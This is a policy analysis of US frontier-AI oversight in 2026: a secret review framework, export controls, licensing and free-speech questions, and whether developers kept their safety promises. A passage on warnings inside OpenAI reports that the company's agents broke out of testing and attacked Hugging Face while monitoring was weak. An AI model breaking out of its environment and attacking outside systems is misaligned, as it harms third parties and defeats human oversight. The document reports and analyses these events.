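The administration finished the review framework in early August and decided not to publish it. It shows the text only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. Axios could not establish who qualifies as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments can. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered.

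Companies submit closed models, which run on the developer's own servers. The framework explicitly places no restriction on open-weight models once they are released (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*). It could do little by then, because anyone may have downloaded the files. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls have to work at some other chokepoint. Reviewing an open-weight model is most useful before publication, but the reported process is built around closed models.

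Export law has a similar gap, since the regulations generally exempt software that its developer has already published. The government could cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic had kept control of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, which is the riskier way to release a model, the same letter would probably have had no effect.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to seek Washington's goodwill. Critics told Axios that the framework could therefore give Chinese companies an advantage. The administration has considered measures against these companies, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Such a rule could keep the models out of large businesses, but hackers could still download them.

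### Does this amount to licensing?

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, that the supposedly voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion from the political left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On this view, the June letter was an implicit threat to every later developer, so companies now have reason to expect that they need approval. OpenAI asked for approval, waited and received it, as it would have done under a licensing law.

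The executive order's explicit disclaimer of licensing is a weak reply, because it covers only the section on voluntary review, and Commerce acted under a different law. A stronger reply is that two cases in one month don't make a system. The controls on Anthropic followed a specific report about a specific model, and the delay to GPT-5.6 was short. OpenAI released Astra in September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability, so officials have evidently not stopped every powerful model.

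"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July, because both companies needed official approval to offer a model to the public, and one of them had learned what could happen without it. Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future models suggests that the arrangement outlasted the crisis. Whether it still works like a licence depends on what officials would do to a company that skipped the review, and no company is known to have tried. Unlike an ordinary licensing law, the arrangement does not tell companies what they have to prove.

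### What the secrecy costs

Some secrecy in the review is sensible. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which flaws the agency knows about. These reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or the grounds on which they may object. Keeping the rules secret also prevents developers outside the framework from preparing for them.

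Without published reasons, suspicions of favouritism are also hard to dispel. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to models with comparable abilities. But officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026), although a second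 agency's review would have given some protection against a decision motivated by a grudge.

Officials could also abuse the power to choose trusted partners in ways that are harder to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which officials give one political party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public would have no way of finding out.

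The framework gives a company no way to appeal an unfavourable decision, since the executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The company can only negotiate, which favours those with good connections in Washington.

The June controls also hurt people the government wanted to protect. Only organisations using Mythos 5 for cyber defence had access to it, and they lost it without warning, as CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, complained. Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to get it back. The ban on foreign staff could have kept some of Anthropic's engineers from working on the fix. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of government oversight argued that the shutdown had not improved safety at all.

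These arguments are about how officials acted, and they don't settle what should happen when a company insists on releasing something truly dangerous. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) objects that a voluntary review can't bind an unwilling developer. It proposes making review compulsory for cyber ability first, because testers can establish fairly objectively whether a model found and exploited a flaw. The article is right about the tests, but the Fable dispute was about safeguards, and both sides agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about how much it mattered.

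### How many models can officials review at once?

A review also needs enough staff. The average number of models under review equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the length of each review. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, or about two a month. At that rate, officials would be reviewing about two models at a time if each review took 30 days, and about six if each took 90 days, as in the May draft.

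An agency staffed for the average number of reviews would often fall behind, because models don't arrive evenly. If they arrive independently at a steady average rate, the probability of having a given number under review follows a Poisson distribution.

| Length of review | Average number under review | Chance of exceeding that average | Review teams needed to keep up about 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
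| 30 days | 2 | 32% | 4 |
| 90 days | 6 | 39% | 10 |

Several frontier models were released close together in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If each had gone through a 30-day review just before release, all three would have been under review from 23 August to 1 September. With 90-day reviews, Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, would have entered review on 11 August, while the other three were still being reviewed. A 90-day review is also longer than the ten weeks between the releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so officials could still have been studying one model when its successor was ready.

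These figures count each model once. Officials would have more work if they also tested changes to safeguards, such as the filter Anthropic built in June. They would have much less if they reviewed only models with a clear jump in cyber ability, which is a good reason to keep the threshold for review high.

The government may not be equipped to handle even two at a time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies designing the process, has lost a third of its staff, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The executive order provides no new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has relevant experience, but the order gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

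If the 30 days run out before the testers finish, the developer may legally release the model, but it might wait because it can't know how officials would react. A shortage of testers could then delay releases without anyone deciding that the models are dangerous.

### A legal power to block a release

Several critics of the June controls want the government to have this kind of power, but under a statute. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei called for a power to block or deter the release of a model found to present unacceptable risks. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily. It describes two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

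Amodei's proposal is the clearest about who should supply the proof. The government would act "in light of third-party assessment", so officials could not rely only on their own reading of a competitor's report. The proposal would still need to define "unacceptable". The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher threshold, an imminent catastrophic risk. As Anthropic describes them, the flaws Amazon reported would not have met it. The Center for American Progress doesn't propose a standard of proof.

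Anthropic has suggested a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, which could help define what counts as one. It would score a technique on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first two. A regulated company should not write its own test, but Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and officials could adapt it.

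The FRONTIER Act is the most specific about time limits. Its 45-day provisional order alone could last two and a half times as long as the controls on Fable 5. The Center for American Progress does not specify a number of days. Under Amodei's November outline, a block would presumably end once the model's safeguards matched its abilities.

The Center for American Progress goes furthest on publication and appeal. It would require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever officials tried to restrict a model, whichever law they used. If these requirements applied only to the new statute, a future administration could avoid them by sending another export letter. Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic asks for a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Judicial review would be the usual way to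 secure both.

A good statute has to let officials act at short notice when the danger is real, because no court or outside laboratory can settle a technical dispute in an hour. Congress could let officials suspend a model for a few days on preliminary evidence, then require them to publish their reasons and convince a judge, with independent testers comparing the model with others already on sale. The Fable controls would probably have failed that comparison in the first week. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also argues for remedies short of a shutdown. An official who could order a stricter filter, or limit a model to vetted users, would have less reason to impose a worldwide ban.

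Congress may not act soon, but the executive branch has another way to make reviews harder to refuse. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how the government's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014 became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017 and then spread to private companies through government contracts. Officials could similarly buy AI only from developers that submit to review. The requirement would then have a firmer legal footing than the June letter, but a developer willing to give up federal business could still refuse review.

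### Prior approval and the First Amendment

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to screen films in advance only if the censor carried the burden of proof, decided within a short fixed time and got a prompt ruling from a court. The June letter met none of these conditions, since Anthropic had to win back permission with no deadline for an answer and no judge involved.

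The conditions apply only if releasing a model counts as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear for model weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. That is prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system during an emergency. Critics of the June controls also want safeguards similar to those in *Freedman*, for other reasons.

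Precedent from the 1990s could support either side in a legal challenge to such a rule. The government then required a licence to export encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States* that this was an unconstitutional restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. Nobody can read billions of model weights the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works, so the government could argue that it is controlling what a model does rather than any idea it expresses. That argument is stronger for a closed model like Fable 5, which looks more like a service than a publication, although Legion LegalTech's lawsuit claims that the model's outputs are protected information.

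Making a request instead of issuing an order does not necessarily avoid the problem. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had sent booksellers notices that certain books were objectionable. The Supreme Court treated this supposedly voluntary system as unlawful censorship because the notices carried a threat of prosecution. A developer in OpenAI's position could make a similar argument about a request that came two weeks after a rival's models became unavailable. It would have to show that the request restricted speech, and be willing to sue the officials who might review its next model.

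Open-weight developers have the best claim to be publishers, and they release the models that officials can't recall. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight AI.

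## Have companies kept their promises?

Since officials' power to block a model is legally uncertain, the main limit on most releases is still the developer's own promises. The value of a promise depends on how strong it was, whether the company kept it, and whether keeping it reduced the risk. A company can keep a promise and still leave a risk unaddressed. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. This did not break the 2023 White House promise on testing, which covered only public releases, but the tests came too late to protect against anything the model did during that period.

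Most of the evidence is about how strong the promises are and whether companies kept them. Anyone can read a safety framework, and outsiders can usually see whether a system card came out on time. To learn whether a promise reduced risk, outsiders would have to know what would have happened without it. If a developer delays a model by a month and nobody builds a weapon, the delay may have stopped someone from building one, or nobody may have been planning to.

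### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how strong the promises are. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scores all twelve frameworks from the Seoul signatories on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting thresholds, reducing the risks, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

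The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, and AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop safety rules. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, so impossible criteria can't fully explain the low scores.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. xAI got 50% even though its policy said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. The study scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, before the company dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026.

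Scores for audits and outside evaluation were mixed. G42 scored 90% for promising yearly external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual third-party reviews, which cover whether the company followed its procedures but not whether they worked. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference, an issue Anthropic and OpenAI later negotiated with evaluators.

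### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers what companies do as well as what they write. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts graded evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

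| Company | SaferAI score for its framework | Institute's overall score | Institute's grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | D |
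| Nvidia | 16% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Magic | 11% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Naver | 10% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Cohere | 8% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | 0.87 | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | No framework | 0.33 | F |

The index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making those promises depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework, partly because the panel found its definitions and thresholds the most detailed.

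The texts of the companies' safety frameworks support the finding that some companies have weakened their commitments. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

### How the raters affect the scores

The two ratings agree on the top two companies, but this is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would give. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when assessing frameworks, although its own panel gave the grades.

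SaferAI's ranking also depends on its weights. Without the governance group, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 therefore probably had a better idea than most companies of what SaferAI wanted to see, though that doesn't mean its score is wrong.

Companies score higher on both ratings by putting things in writing. In SaferAI's study, a company could do well with a long framework that it ignored, and would do badly with a short one even if its internal controls were excellent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a process existed on paper, not its quality.

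The institute's views probably matter more to its index. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company that thinks the ban is a bad idea loses credit for saying so. The panel includes prominent critics of the race to build advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and it gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety. The overall grades also cover subjects such as military contracts and harm to children, so they are a poor measure of whether a company kept its promises on catastrophic risk.

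In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on public evidence that they had done what they promised. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 53%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies have good reasons to keep their security secret, so some of those eleven may be protecting their weights without disclosing it.

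### Missing and late safety documents

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a safety report for every significant new public release. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, as Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later. Google called the release experimental and published a model card, a short form of system card, in mid-April.

This looks like a breach, though a brief one. The promise had no exception for experimental models, and Google advertised this one as its most capable yet. People used the model for weeks without a safety report to read.

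xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. It published a card about six weeks later. The framework itself was still a draft in July. Stelling and colleagues point out that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final version in August, the thresholds were gone. The company may have had a good technical reason for removing them, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for its changes.

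### Disputes over what a framework requires

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

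Google's first answer is weak because the same weights can do much more with extra time to reason. If the second answer is accurate, Google may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, but it published no results for outsiders to check. A reasoning score is also a poor measure of ability in biology or cyberattack, so the jump was a reason for Google to test again but was not itself evidence of danger.

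The same month, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability. Before large-scale internal use of such a model, the framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and the group argued that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

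OpenAI's interpretation may be what its staff originally meant. But outsiders get little reassurance when a company writes an ambiguous rule and then chooses the reading that lets it go ahead. Model Republic notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back to at least 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post report that the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into a week to meet a launch date, and invited staff to the launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful for its safety team but denied cutting corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's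 launch party even before testing began*. The White House promise required testing but set no minimum length, so even a rushed test could satisfy it.

The New York Times published a more serious report on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

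OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that it needed to improve its safety work faster, as quoted in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation.

The reporters saw the messages, which makes this much better evidence than an anonymous recollection. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' account. Better monitoring might well have helped, judging by OpenAI's later estimate.

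If the report is accurate, OpenAI took a serious risk but did not clearly break any of its public commitments. At Seoul, it had agreed to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and no public commitment specified how closely it had to monitor a model during testing.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few days later and similarly wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI responded that it keeps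 strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson is only one former employee, but few people were better placed to compare the published reports with the work behind them.

OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access is also in dispute. When the company announced a pilot programme in November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI may widen the access later. Outsiders can at least judge how far the programme falls short, because "employee level" has a fairly plain meaning.

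### Promises that cost something to keep

A company's promise is best tested when it is hard to keep. Anthropic passed one such test in May 2025, when it followed its policy by activating its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model was dangerous. The safeguards took a great deal of staff time, and their filters blocked many harmless questions from scientists.

Anthropic's record on those safeguards is flawed, because it left the filters off contractors' conversations for months. It disclosed this even though it might have avoided criticism by keeping quiet, which is another example of a company keeping a promise despite some disadvantage to itself.

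OpenAI's framework also had an effect in August 2026, when the company held back parts of Astra's development. By the end of September it had paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Giving up a planned release is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI did so during intense public criticism, so it isn't clear how much the framework influenced the decision.

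Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview and its training delay in November were voluntary. They are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but not that its written promises bind it. Nobody has yet seen a developer keep a promise that required it to stop training for a year, and Anthropic withdrew the promise most likely to require this before having to act on it.

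### Why breaches are hard to prove

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to judging whether companies have kept their promises. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of enough acceleration to cross it. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration that is "substantial" compared with historical rates. If a model made research 2.2 times as fast, a critic who learned that number could argue under the old wording that the model had crossed the threshold, but under the new wording Google could reply that the acceleration is not substantial.

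Companies can also change a promise before anyone tests it. If a company is free to revise any promise that becomes inconvenient, a perfect record of compliance means very little. A fair assessment has to compare the company's conduct with the promise in force at the time, and separately judge whether the company had a good reason for any change to that promise.

The most important facts are often private. Outsiders could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, but they could not see that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors. Known breaches therefore mostly involve documents, which are easy to check, although a late document may matter much less than a missing safeguard.

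Counting breaches is misleading because it makes the companies that disclose the least look the best. Mistral has published no framework, so it can't break one, while Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages in which critics can find faults.

### Holding companies to their word

| Means | When it can first work | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | As soon as an employee notices a problem | Alert executives, the board or officials |
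| Board oversight | Before release | Reverse the decision |
| Annual review | Up to a year after the breach | Identify the breach and recommend changes |
| Reputation | Once the public knows | Cost the company recruits, customers and political goodwill |
| Legal liability | Usually after release, and often after harm | Impose fines or damages |

Employees have the best chance of spotting a broken promise in time. Anthropic's 2025 policy let its staff report breaches anonymously and ruled out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and even the leading companies scored close to zero on standards for investigating reports. The index also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

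Reporting channels don't work if staff are afraid to use them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had followed its working norms and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it was responding to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but the fear could do harm either way, because employees who don't know which conversations with outside experts are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

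OpenAI's framework lets a board committee reverse management's decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for this. Most other companies scored 10% or less on board oversight. But boards have limited information, and the committee can use its power only if it hears about a problem. OpenAI could require executives to pass on any written safety warning that they decide not to act on.

Annual reviews are too slow to prevent a bad release, since a developer may launch several models between reviews. They are more useful for finding neglected procedures. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems might have found the missing contractor filters months earlier, but only by checking where the filters were running as well as checking the paperwork.

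Reputational pressure works best on companies that want to look careful. Google published its missing model card within weeks, although criticism may not have been the only reason. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's index and didn't return the survey this time, so bad grades seem to worry it less.

Liability gives even companies that don't care what critics think a reason to keep their promises, but the fines are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the leading companies. Larger fines would help only if the law also required specific promises, because otherwise companies would have even more reason to word their promises vaguely, using "may" instead of "will".
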